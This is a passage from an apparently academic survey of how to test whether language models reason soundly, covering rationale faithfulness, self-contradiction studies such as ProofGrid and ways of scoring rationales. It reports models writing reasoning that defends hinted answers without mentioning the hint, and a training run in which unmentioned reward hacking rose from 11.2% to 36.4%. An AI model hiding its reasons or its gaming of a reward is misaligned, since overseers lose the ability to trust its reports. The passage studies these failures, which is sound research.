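Atanasova and colleagues compared models that saw their own predicted answer while writing the rationale with models that did not. They found no consistent ranking, but the models that did not see the answer did slightly worse in most cases.

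A model may also settle on its answer before it writes the reasoning that leads up to it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave hinted questions to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes on the models' internal states from before any reasoning appeared. They looked only at cases in which the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The probes predicted which answers the hint would change about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the full reasoning. In these cases, one could largely predict before the reasoning began that it would end by defending the hinted option.

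The hint that changed the most answers was a ready-made answer that the model then had to explain. Hints were least effective on algebra problems from the collection that includes the two trains problem, and much more effective on commonsense questions. One would expect this if a model can justify a wrong answer more easily when the question is open-ended.

Reasoning models often write a long working section before their response to the user, and a grader may see only the response. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the working sections but only 28.6% of the responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Keyword searches are crude, and some of the gap may be ordinary summarising, since a response is usually shorter than the working. Even so, a grader who reads only the response will usually see no acknowledgement of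 the hint.

Training can also change what the working section discloses. Google's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the training also acted on the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (cases of gaming the training score) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

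### Whether faithfulness is needed

Premise 4 fails often enough that nobody should take a stated reason as a record of how the model got its answer. If the tester only wants to know whether the model can infer, though, there is an argument that this doesn't matter:

1. To write a sound rationale for a new question, a model has to get from the given information to the answer.
2. The model reliably writes sound rationales for new questions across the relevant range of cases.

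Therefore the model has inferential competence, however it reached any particular answer.

The example of the student and the odd numbers makes this persuasive. If the student guessed ten results about odd and even numbers and then proved them all, it would be strange to say that the student could not do such proofs, since guessing first would show only how the student likes to work.

The reply is that the first step fails when a model fits its rationale to an answer it already knows. Suppose a student knows from the answer key that the ratio of the trains' speeds is 3/2. The student could subtract the times from one another until something fits: 23 − 17 = 6, 27 − 23 = 4, and 6/4 = 3/2. This method happens to be correct, because the equation for the trains gives 4x = 6y. But a student who found it this way may not know why it works, and without the answer would have had no reason to choose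 6/4 over 27/17.

Knowing the answer helps more with some questions than with others. A student who is told that the sum of two odd numbers is even still has to prove it from the definition of an odd number. But if someone is told that a cheap book will be found in a discount store, they have little left to do except say something favourable about discount stores. The reply is therefore much stronger against one-sentence justifications of multiple-choice answers than against long derivations in which a grader checks every step.

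Whether a grader can fault a rationale also depends on whether the known answer is right. In the hint experiments, models wrote reasoning that ended in a wrong option. If the answer key is correct, no sound rationale for that option exists, so a careful grader can in principle find the fault, even if fluent explanations sway many graders in practice. When a leak or a shortcut gives the model the right answer, a rationale written to fit it may contain no fault.

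A tester who wants to use the argument should therefore keep the answer from the model as far as possible, by using new questions with no list of options and no hints in the prompt. It also helps to change the given information and ask again. If the trains' crossing times change, a rationale fitted to the old answer of 3/2 no longer works, and the model would have to infer or guess the new answer before it could fit a rationale to it.

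## Whether models that explain correctly can also apply and check

If a student explains that two trains passing each other cover their combined length at their combined speed, a teacher will expect the student to solve the problem again with new times. The strong form of premise 3 is that a model that writes a correct explanation should likewise usually succeed wherever the same inference comes up.

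### Why explaining is good evidence in people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that the teacher's confidence is reasonable because people misunderstand things in only a few regular ways. One of their examples is the haiku, a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. Hardly anyone defines a haiku correctly and then keeps writing eight syllables in the second line.

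They state the idea formally. Let X be all the texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to the texts it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

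A person who answers a keystone question correctly must understand the concept. Suppose people only ever thought that a haiku's syllable pattern was 5-7-5 or 5-8-5. One question about the second line would then be a keystone. But a model might define a haiku as 5-7-5 and still accept poems whose last line has six syllables, and it would pass the keystone despite this mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They argue that an exam designed for people is a valid test of models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people do.

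### Defining a concept and using it

In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When they asked it to write in this scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, but it recognised this when they showed it the result.

To find out how common this is, they tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. There were four tasks:

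- Define the concept.
- Classify an example, by saying whether it is an instance of the concept.
- Generate an instance that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- Edit an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for instance by completing a haiku that has a section missing.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When their definition was correct, they still got about 27% of the classifications, 40% of the generated instances and 40% of the edits wrong. (The published figure for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would correspond to guessing.) DeepSeek-R1 made the fewest classification errors, at about 24%, but failed 52% of the edits, tying for the worst result on that task.

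The tasks themselves may account for a good part of these high failure rates. Four of the literary concepts (the haiku, the Shakespearean sonnet, slant rhyme and the anapest) depend on sound, and a model that receives text in chunks has only indirect information about how words sound. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task but misclassified only 18% of the examples. Some of those tasks required algebra as well as a grasp of the concept, because they asked for a table of payoffs in which one player's equilibrium strategy is to choose the first action with a given probability.

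The labels may also be at fault. For the psychological biases, a classification of a Reddit post counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three psychologists, and reasonable people can disagree about whether its writer is catastrophising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with these labels 31% of the time, but experts accepted every example of a bias that it generated and every edit it made.

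A more basic objection is that the formal definition treats a slip as a failure to understand. One wrong answer anywhere is enough to show that f differs from f*, so a poet who understands haiku but occasionally miscounts a syllable would count as not understanding it. It therefore matters whether people who can define a concept fail as often as models do. Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group and offer only examples of mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Some of the examples are convincing, but people also failed many of Studdiford and Lupyan's questions about soup, which nobody would have expected to be hard.

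The failure rates, even if we accept them, are stronger evidence against relying on definitions than against relying on rationales. A model can recall the definition of a haiku from its training data, where it must occur thousands of times. A rationale for a particular case has to connect a definition to that case, for example by pointing out that "tree" and "soft" do not rhyme. The experiment gives good reason not to treat a general explanation as evidence that a model can apply it, but it doesn't settle how much evidence a rationale about a specific new case would provide.

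### When a model contradicts itself

A model that defines a concept correctly but misapplies it might have a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write an example or a non-example of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its text was an example. The answers contradicted the original instruction about 11% of the time. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, o3-mini in under 2%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 2%.

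Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1, which almost never contradicted itself but failed about half of the edits. DeepSeek-R1's failures look more like a consistent misunderstanding, disputed labels or trouble with the extra conditions.

Their second procedure starts with an exam question the model has answered correctly. The model writes five related questions, answers them, and then grades its own answers. It also grades versions of those answers to which it has deliberately added an error. Here the grades were wrong about 31% of the time, and o3-mini's were wrong 33% of the time. So the same model can look almost perfectly coherent or quite incoherent, depending on the test.

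One of their examples shows how hard it is to interpret such a contradiction. Claude wrote a question about two people, where the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers. It answered that the two people are third cousins, then rejected this answer when grading it. The answer was right, because the brothers are the two people's great-grandfathers, so the two people share great-great-grandparents, as third cousins do. Mancoridis and colleagues count both wrong answers and wrong grades as misunderstanding, which is fair as a measure of the model overall, but a tester who wants to know whether a rationale is sound needs to know which error occurred.

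Most of these models are now old. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a very similar test on ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models classified their own examples of a concept as examples 94% of the time and their own non-examples as non-examples 83% of the time. The average contradiction rate was therefore about 11%, the same as in the earlier test. This doesn't show that models haven't improved, because the new test used different concepts and asked for unusual examples. Results also varied widely between models. On non-examples, GPT-5 was consistent 96% of the time and Mistral Large only 28%.

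### Inferences that models write but reject on their own

A contradiction is easier to interpret if something other than a model can decide which side is right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them or restore missing parts. The models use a formal language small enough to explain in a short prompt, and a program checks the result. The program tolerates minor slips in notation and finds the first real error. The problems consist of letters joined by words like "and", "or" and "if", so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

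In one task, each model had to prove 300 theorems. At one point GPT-5.2 wrongly inferred A15 from "A16 or A15", which is also true if A16 is true and A15 is false. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A4 from A10 and "if A4, then A10", which is like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou then collected every proof by nine leading models that contained such an error. They picked one faulty step from each proof and asked the model that had written it whether the step's conclusion followed from its premises. The models rejected all 928 steps. A model that always answered "no" would have done the same, but these models also gave suitable counterexamples. They rated the questions as easy, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard).

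The Epistemic Stability Index turns this into a score. Let r be the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model itself rejects. The index is

ESI = 1 − log(1 + γr) / log(1 + γ)

with γ set to 5. It is 1 if the model never contradicts itself and 0 if every proof contains a contradiction. For GPT-5.2, r is 58/300, or about 0.19, and the index is 0.62, the best of the nine. For GPT-5, r is 160/300, or 0.53, and the index is 0.27.

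The logarithm makes the index fall quickly when r is small, so one should not read it as a probability. Arkoudas and Batzoglou do so when they say that a random proof by GPT-5.2 has a nearly 40% chance of conflicting with the model's own judgements. The actual share is 19%. They also say that a proof is more likely than not to contain a conflict for more than half of the nine models, but this is true of only two, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

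Rare slips are enough to produce numbers like these. Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimate that GPT-5.2 makes a logical error in slightly under 1% of its proof lines. If errors were independent and occurred in exactly 1% of lines, a 50-line proof would be error-free only about 61% of the time (0.99^50). Some slips may also come from models mixing up names. Gemini 3.1 Pro cites premise 16 in its bad inference, but citing premise 15, "if not A4, then not A10", would have made the inference valid.

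Arkoudas and Batzoglou think this needs a further explanation, because a beginner who believed that A15 follows from "A16 or A15" would say so when asked directly, and a competent mathematician would not write it at all. They suggest that the design of language models is part of the cause. A conventional program can run a small calculation in isolation, whereas in a language model everything in the context can influence each step, so a long proof may interfere with an inference that the model would get right if asked about it alone. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it against simpler explanations, such as that a direct question makes the model look harder for a counterexample.

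Given this result, an elementary error in a long rationale is weak evidence that the model can't make that inference, so someone grading the rationale may underestimate the model's competence with single steps. But getting single steps right doesn't show that the model can combine fifty of them without a mistake, and one bad step makes a proof invalid.

### Right verdicts and right explanations

ProofGrid also tests whether a model that judges a proof correctly can justify its verdict. In one task, models check 200 chains of equations. Each line replaces part of an expression in the line before, as when the rule f(X) = k(X, X) lets one replace f(a) with k(a, a). About half of the chains contain a planted error. If a model calls a chain correct, it must list the part replaced at each step, its position in the expression, the equation used and the result. If it calls a chain faulty, it must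 identify and correct the first error.

The results for some of the models, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 93 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 75 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 71 | 28 |
| o3 | 88 | 58 | 30 |
| o3-mini | 67 | 25 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 4 | 58 |

The gap is clearly smaller in the stronger models and has almost closed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best verdicts, still got the explanation wrong for more than a quarter of the chains. Some of these failures are probably minor. When models accepted a correct chain, their most common mistake was to give the wrong position for a change, even where they had identified the change itself and the equation behind it. None of these models is among the leading ones at the end of 2026, so the gap may have narrowed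 further.

Another ProofGrid task shows why it is still worth asking for the explanation. The task includes 53 proofs with a planted error and 247 correct ones. DeepSeek-V3 called every proof faulty, so it gave the right verdict on all 53 faulty ones. When it also had to point to the error, its score on those fell from 100% to 2%. GPT-5.2's score fell from 91% to 64%, and Gemini 3 Pro's only from 98% to 91%.

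A model could check chains well without being able to build them reliably. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou removed a stretch of about 12 steps on average from a chain, Gemini 3.1 Pro filled 82% of the gaps correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 filled only 41%, although 99% of its verdicts were correct.

Success in one proof system did not carry over to another either. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 94% of a set of theorems in ProofGrid's usual language, which resembles ordinary argument. It proved only 12% of a generally easier set in a Hilbert system, which has three axiom patterns and a single rule, that "q" follows from "p" and "if p, then q". People find such systems awkward too. Even the proof that A implies not-not-A took Gemini 3.1 Pro nine steps and GPT-5.2 twenty-five. The low score is therefore weak evidence of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the logic, but it shows that success with one kind of proof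 can be limited evidence of success with others.

### A wrong reason for a right answer

Graders of rationales most need to notice when a right answer comes with a bad reason. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether models can do this with their own text. They told each model to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, without hinting that the explanation was wrong. In their sample response, 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. They then asked the same model, in a separate query, whether the text gave the right answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning.

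The models said yes in 79% of cases. GPT-4o did so every time and GPT-5 only 47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. These results don't establish that GPT-4o is the better judge of reasons, because no outside grader checked that the explanations were actually wrong. GPT-5 may have written some acceptable explanations and then correctly passed them. The researchers also left out cases where models refused to write a wrong explanation.

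GPT-4o may have got its perfect score by tending to say yes rather than by judging the reasons. In every test of this kind in the study, "yes" counted as agreement, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%, both when asked whether its bad reasons were bad and when asked whether its good reasons were good. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they need to separate this tendency from real consistency. They could ask a single question, "Is this reasoning correct?", about both good and bad reasons, and score each model by the lower of its two success rates, as Hasan and colleagues did with their questions about "probably" and "might".

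Models did worst with incomplete reasons. They had to give a right answer with an explanation that left out something essential, and then recognise that it was incomplete, which they did only 46% of the time. But the sample response in the instructions is doubtful. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete reason is that 11 "is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3". The researchers say that one would also have to rule out 5. But checking 2 and 3 is enough, because any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 11 is about 3.3. A model could reasonably have called this reason complete, and the test would have marked it as inconsistent.

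Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness either, because a model that approves its own rationale may be making the same mistake twice. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, such as failing to ask enough about a patient's fainting episode. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. However, the comparison covered only a handful of models, and within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. The link also became much weaker when they left out the test of incomplete reasons, which is the test most open to doubt.

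### Tasks that would strengthen a justification test

These results suggest pairing each rationale with a few short tasks that call for the same inference. For example, the tester could reword the stick item so that a woman carries a suitcase in the first sentence and her hands are empty in the second. This removes the familiar words but keeps the right answer, contradiction. ProofGrid contains a much harder case of this kind. Some of its problems amount to deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match, but the models are given only formulas made of letters. In more than a dozen of the 70 problems of this type, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the colouring problem and reasoned about it as such. In one, it noted that four of the points were all connected to one another and so could not be coloured with three colours. This is much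 better evidence that the model can apply the idea than a textbook definition of graph colouring would be.

The tester could also change a premise so that the answer changes. If the adult has the stick strapped to their back, they could be empty-handed, and the right answer becomes "neutral". A model that repeats its sentence about hands has probably matched the words "stick" and "empty-handed" without drawing the inference. The tester should write the changed version and its answer key. Mancoridis and Hitzig instead had models rewrite multiple-choice questions so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option 77% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 30%, but a model that chose wrongly might have failed to rewrite the question properly.

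Finally, the tester could ask the model in a new conversation whether a single step from its own rationale is sound. The test should mix sound steps with faulty ones, so that a model can't do well by always accepting or always rejecting. If the model rejects its own faulty step, the rationale is still unsound, but the error was probably a slip. If it defends the step, for example by repeating that holding a stick takes both hands, the misunderstanding is more stable, and the tester should expect it to cause errors in other cases.

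Asking more questions of one kind may add less than asking a mixture. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter exam, in which a model had to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly to be credited with understanding. Passing this exam was only slightly better at predicting whether the model would get ten further classifications right. Getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since even a model with 90% accuracy on each question would do so only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A tester who has room for only three extra questions would therefore probably do better to use one of each kind.

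## How the quality of a rationale is scored

Even with these extra tasks, someone still has to grade the rationale. Premise 5 in the argument for grading reasons is that graders can tell sound rationales from merely fluent ones. How well they can do this depends partly on the scoring method, and several common methods don't check soundness.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A grader can err by passing a faulty rationale or by flagging a sound one. Sensitivity is the share of faulty rationales that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of sound ones that it passes. A useful grader needs both to be high, since one that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 0%.

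Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had seven models choose the better of two answers and explain their choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the explanations, and a person checked 120 of the grades:

| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, according to the person | 68 | 0 |
| Sound, according to the person | 10 | 42 |

In this sample, the grader's sensitivity is 68/68, or 100%, and its specificity is 42/52, or 81%. But the sample contains all 78 explanations that the grader flagged and only 42 of the 622 that it passed. If the other passed explanations were also sound, the specificity on the full set would be 622/632, or 98%. The sensitivity is much less certain. Finding no faults in the 42 passed explanations is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 7% among all 622. At that rate, the grader would have missed 44 faulty explanations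 and caught 68 of 112, or 61%. The person could also see the grader's verdicts, which probably increased agreement.

Grading errors distort a model's overall score. If a share θ of its rationales are sound, the share that the grader passes will on average be

P = θ × specificity + (1 − θ) × (1 − sensitivity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. (They use the two terms the other way round, because they ask how well a grader recognises correct responses.) If half of a model's rationales are sound, this grader passes 45% + 15% = 60%. If 90% are sound, it passes only 84%. The weaker model looks better than it is, and the stronger one looks worse. A tester who knows the error rates can undo this by solving for θ:

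θ = (P + sensitivity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To estimate the error rates, people have to label a calibration sample. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the tester needs about 200 labelled responses to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can even reverse a comparison between two models if the tester estimates the grader's error rates on one and applies them to the other. Suppose 60% of model A's rationales are sound and 50% of model B's are. The grader has the error rates above for model A, but catches only half of model B's faulty rationales. It then passes 66% of A's rationales and 70% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 60% for A and 67% for B, so the worse model appears to be ahead.

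### Comparing words with a reference

For the stick item, where "contradiction" is the right answer, consider three possible rationales:

- Sound: "Anyone gripping a stick has something in their hand."
- Vacuous: "An adult who holds a stick is not empty-handed."
- Fluent but wrong: "Holding a stick implies using both hands, so the adult is not walking away."

The last one argues for the right answer, but a stick takes only one hand, and people can walk with both hands full.

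The cheapest way to score a rationale is to count the words it shares with the reference rationale. If the two texts have c and r words and share m of them, a common score is

F1 = 2m / (c + r)

The reference is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", which has 11 words. The sound rationale has 9 words and shares only "a" and "stick" with it, so it scores 4/20, or 0.20. The vacuous rationale scores 0.60 and the wrong one 0.64. The method measures similarity of wording, so it ranks the three in almost exactly the wrong order.

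BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, also counts shared runs of several words. *WT5?!* (2020), which describes a model trained to explain its predictions, uses BLEU but says that such scores measure the quality of an explanation only loosely. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words instead of their spelling, so it can give credit for synonyms. But it still measures similarity to one explanation, when there may be many good ones.

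### Matching structured derivations

A tester can reduce the problem of wording by breaking each rationale into simple facts. *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) does this for 4,588 questions that require combining facts from several articles. Each fact has three parts, such as "Malfunkshun / is / a rock band", and the set of facts supporting an answer is called a derivation. For each question, three crowdworkers each wrote a reference derivation.

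To score a model's derivation, a program pairs its facts with those in a reference, using each fact at most once. It gives each pair a similarity from 0 to 1 and chooses the pairing with the highest total. If this total is c, the model's derivation has d facts and the reference has g, then

precision = c/d, recall = c/g, F1 = 2c/(d + g)

In one example from the paper, a model gives three facts and the reference has five. The best pairing has similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, which add up to 1.9. The precision is therefore 1.9/3 = 0.63, the recall 1.9/5 = 0.38 and the F1 score 0.475. The program does this for all three references and keeps the best match.

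Derivations score higher when they are compared with several references. When qualified crowdworkers wrote new derivations for 100 questions, they scored 69.0 out of 100 against one reference, 73.2 against two and 75.6 against three. The remaining gap of about 24 points presumably comes mostly from differences in wording and choice of facts.

The weak point is the similarity measure, which counts the characters one has to insert, delete or change to turn one phrase into another. Suppose that in the reference, a town "is in" a region. A model that writes "is located in" has added 8 characters to make a phrase of 13, so the similarity is 1 − 8/13, or 0.38. A model that writes "is not in" gets a higher score of 0.56, even though the statement is false, because it has added only 4 characters to make a phrase of 9.

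Inoue and colleagues also tested a simple program that took the main verb and its object from each sentence already marked as relevant. It scored 55.4 without making any inferences. A moderately good score therefore shows that a system can extract facts, but not that it can combine them.

### Asking people to rate rationales

People can recognise a good reason even when its wording is unfamiliar, so many researchers ask them to rate rationales. In *WT5?!*, five crowdworkers see the question, the model's answer and its explanation, and say whether the explanation supports the answer. This favours relevant explanations, but a worker could reasonably say yes to the vacuous rationale about the stick, and a careless worker could say yes to the wrong rationale.

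Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, asked five yes-or-no questions about each explanation: whether it is a well-formed sentence, supports the label, is factually correct, gives a valid path of reasoning, and adds new information. Because the questions are separate, a false explanation can still get credit for its grammar.

They then checked whether better-rated explanations were also more useful to another model. They trained one small model only to write explanations for ECQA, and another to both write explanations and classify answers. They gave the explanations, along with the questions, to a third model, BERT.

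| | Explanation-only model | Explaining and classifying model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated as valid reasoning (%) | 28.5 | 10.7 | 49 |
| BERTScore similarity to the human explanations | 0.31 | 0.25 | – |
| BERT's accuracy with the explanations (%) | 46.0 | 46.8 | 94.5 |

BERT got 33.8% right without explanations. Both sets of machine-written explanations raised its accuracy by about the same amount, even though raters found valid reasoning nearly three times as often in one set as in the other. Kunz and colleagues suggest that made-up details, which raters mark down, may still give a classifier useful context.

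How much an explanation helps a model is a poor standard for judging ratings of its soundness, so the ratings weren't necessarily bad. People found valid reasoning in only half of the human-written explanations, yet the explanations raised BERT's accuracy to 94.5%, probably because their wording gave away the answer, as it did in CoS-E. Also, three of the researchers did the rating, and the models were small even for 2022.

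Ratings do not seem to predict how useful an explanation is to people either. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people rated explanations of a model's predictions and then guessed what the model would do with a slightly changed input. On text data, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the accuracy of these guesses, so any benefit is probably small.

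### Measuring whether a rationale helps a person

Instead of asking people for their opinion of a rationale, a tester can check whether it helps them. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had five people answer each question before and after reading a rationale and took the majority answer each time. They called a rationale

- useful if the answer was wrong before and right after,
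- not useful if the answer was wrong after, and
- unsure if the answer was right both times.

Of the rationales that GPT-3 and two smaller models wrote for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, 18% were useful and 35% were not. It was unclear whether the other 47% were useful. Usefulness was almost unrelated to BERTScore (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1) or to whether the model had answered correctly.

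This method gives a high score to any rationale that leads people to the right answer, even if it contains false statements. For example, one question asks whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The rationale says that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The movement belongs to the early twentieth century, but Joshi and colleagues list the rationale among their useful examples because readers correctly concluded that he could have. With only two possible answers, some people may also switch to the right one just because they doubt their first choice.

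A stricter test is whether the rationale helps people answer related questions. For example, one rationale says that the Moscow Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland 85, so the Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland. Someone who understood this should also be able to say which is bigger. Joshi and colleagues found that useful rationales helped people answer such questions, while rationales in the "not useful" group often misled them.

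They turned this into an automatic score called GEN-U, in which language models stand in for the people. For each related question, the score is

- −1 if the model is wrong with the rationale,
- 0 if it is right with and without the rationale, and
- 1 if it is right only with the rationale.

The most common value becomes the rationale's score. GEN-U was more closely associated with usefulness to humans than the model's accuracy was (0.23 against 0.04), but the association was still weak. Training a model to raise its GEN-U score increased the share of useful rationales only from 15% to 17%.

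### Measuring the information a rationale adds

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, designed a score that gives no credit for restating the question and answer. They first combine the two into a baseline sentence. For the question of where mushrooms can be kept fresh, the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train two models to predict the answer. One sees only the baseline b, and the other sees the baseline and the rationale r. If the two models give the answer y probabilities of p(y | b) and p(y | r, b), the score is

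REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

Suppose the baseline alone gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5. The rationale "Cold slows the growth of microbes that spoil food" might raise this to 0.8, for a score of log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, using natural logarithms. The rationale "The refrigerator keeps mushrooms fresh" would leave it at about 0.5, for a score of about zero. A rationale that supported "cupboard" might lower it to 0.1, for a score of −1.61.

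The human rationales in ECQA had an average REV score of 0.79 and those in CoS-E had 0.24, which fits the evidence that ECQA's rationales are more informative. REV also ranked four sources of ECQA rationales in the same order as human raters, while two earlier measures based on accuracy did not.

The REV score depends on whether a rationale makes the answer easier to predict, and a false rationale can do that too. For a question about where you would put a car near your house, the human rationale (that a driveway is a place near the house where a car can be put) scored 0.48, while "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43. For a question about what a lethal injection leads to, a model's rationale that "you can be injected into your own body and die" scored 1.46. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV does not account for whether a rationale is true.

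REV also can't exceed −log p(y | b), because a probability can't exceed 1. The baseline for an e-SNLI item states that one sentence implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the other, which reveals the label, so even a good rationale can add almost nothing. This may partly explain why e-SNLI's human rationales average only 0.08, although Chen and colleagues attribute the low average to the repetitive templates used in many of them.

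### Scoring reasons against a checklist

Most of the methods so far score a rationale only on how similar, convincing or helpful it is. A checklist instead lists the points a good rationale should make. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used checklists to grade the reasons models give when they act as judges.

They started with comparisons in which experts had chosen the better of two responses and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and the researchers kept comparisons with three to seven of them. The model being tested then makes its own choice and lists its five main reasons. Another model matches these with the expert's points and gives each match a score from 0 to 1. Each reason can count for only one point, so a model can't collect several points with one vague remark. The overall score, called rationale consistency, is

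RC = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / n_k)

where N is the number of comparisons, n_k is the number of expert points in comparison k, and S_k is the highest total score that the model's reasons can get for it.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that you should play your game in advance. The expert preferred response B, noting that response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the expert's four points. Those o3-mini gave matched none, because it praised B's emoji, clear labels and heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length of A.

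The score measures how many of the expert's points a model finds, not whether everything the model says is true. A valid reason that the expert didn't mention adds nothing to the score, and a false reason carries no penalty beyond using up one of the five places on the list. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4, but this doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were bad.

Wang and colleagues also used the checklists to train judges. When they rewarded a model only for choosing the right response, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons in which it praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that conflicted with its reasoning. They got the best results by multiplying the two rewards, so that the model got no reward unless it both chose the right response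 and gave good reasons. This raised rationale consistency to 0.37 and nearly eliminated one-sided praise.

The models trained on both also chose the right response more often. On two other benchmarks for judges, the larger model averaged 84.6% when trained on both and 80.3% when trained only on outcomes. On a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, rationale consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, so much of the larger gain on the original dataset may come from learning which points its experts tend to make. Outcome-only training lowered rationale consistency on both sets, so the evidence that it harms rationales is stronger than the evidence that training on both improves them in general.

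### Crediting only the specific error

Li and colleagues used a stricter rule in the study with the 120 checked grades. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer with one planted error, which could be an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. A judge had to choose between this answer and a correct one and explain its choice. The grader gave credit only if the explanation identified the planted error. It gave none for a general statement that one answer was "more accurate" or for pointing out a different error.

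This makes it hard to earn credit with a stock phrase, but it can be unfair. If GPT-4o accidentally added a second error, a judge that found only the accidental error would get no credit. The grader also made mistakes with missing qualifications, which were the subject of six of the ten sound explanations it wrongly flagged. It is harder to tell whether an explanation has correctly identified an omission than whether it has correctly identified a false statement.

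Li and colleagues graded explanations only when the judge had made the right choice. On a set of hard items, GPT-4o-mini named the error in 75% of the graded cases. But because it often made the wrong choice, they estimate that it got both the choice and the explanation right only 20% of the time, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The samples are small, and the confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's 75% runs from 25% to 100%.

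### Finding the first false step

A grader can check a long derivation by looking for the first wrong step. In *FaithSieve* (2026), the grader is given a proof with numbered steps and must either call it correct or give the number of the earliest step that makes it unreliable. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that the grader correctly calls valid or invalid. Exact accuracy also requires the right step number when a proof is invalid.

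Suppose a grader checks 40 valid proofs and 60 invalid ones. It passes 32 of the valid proofs and flags 54 of the invalid ones, but identifies the first false step in only 36 of those. Its binary accuracy is (32 + 54)/100 = 86%, and its exact accuracy is (32 + 36)/100 = 68%. The 18-point difference comes from the invalid proofs that it flagged at the wrong step. People don't always agree on which step is the first false one, so exact accuracy may understate how good a grader is.

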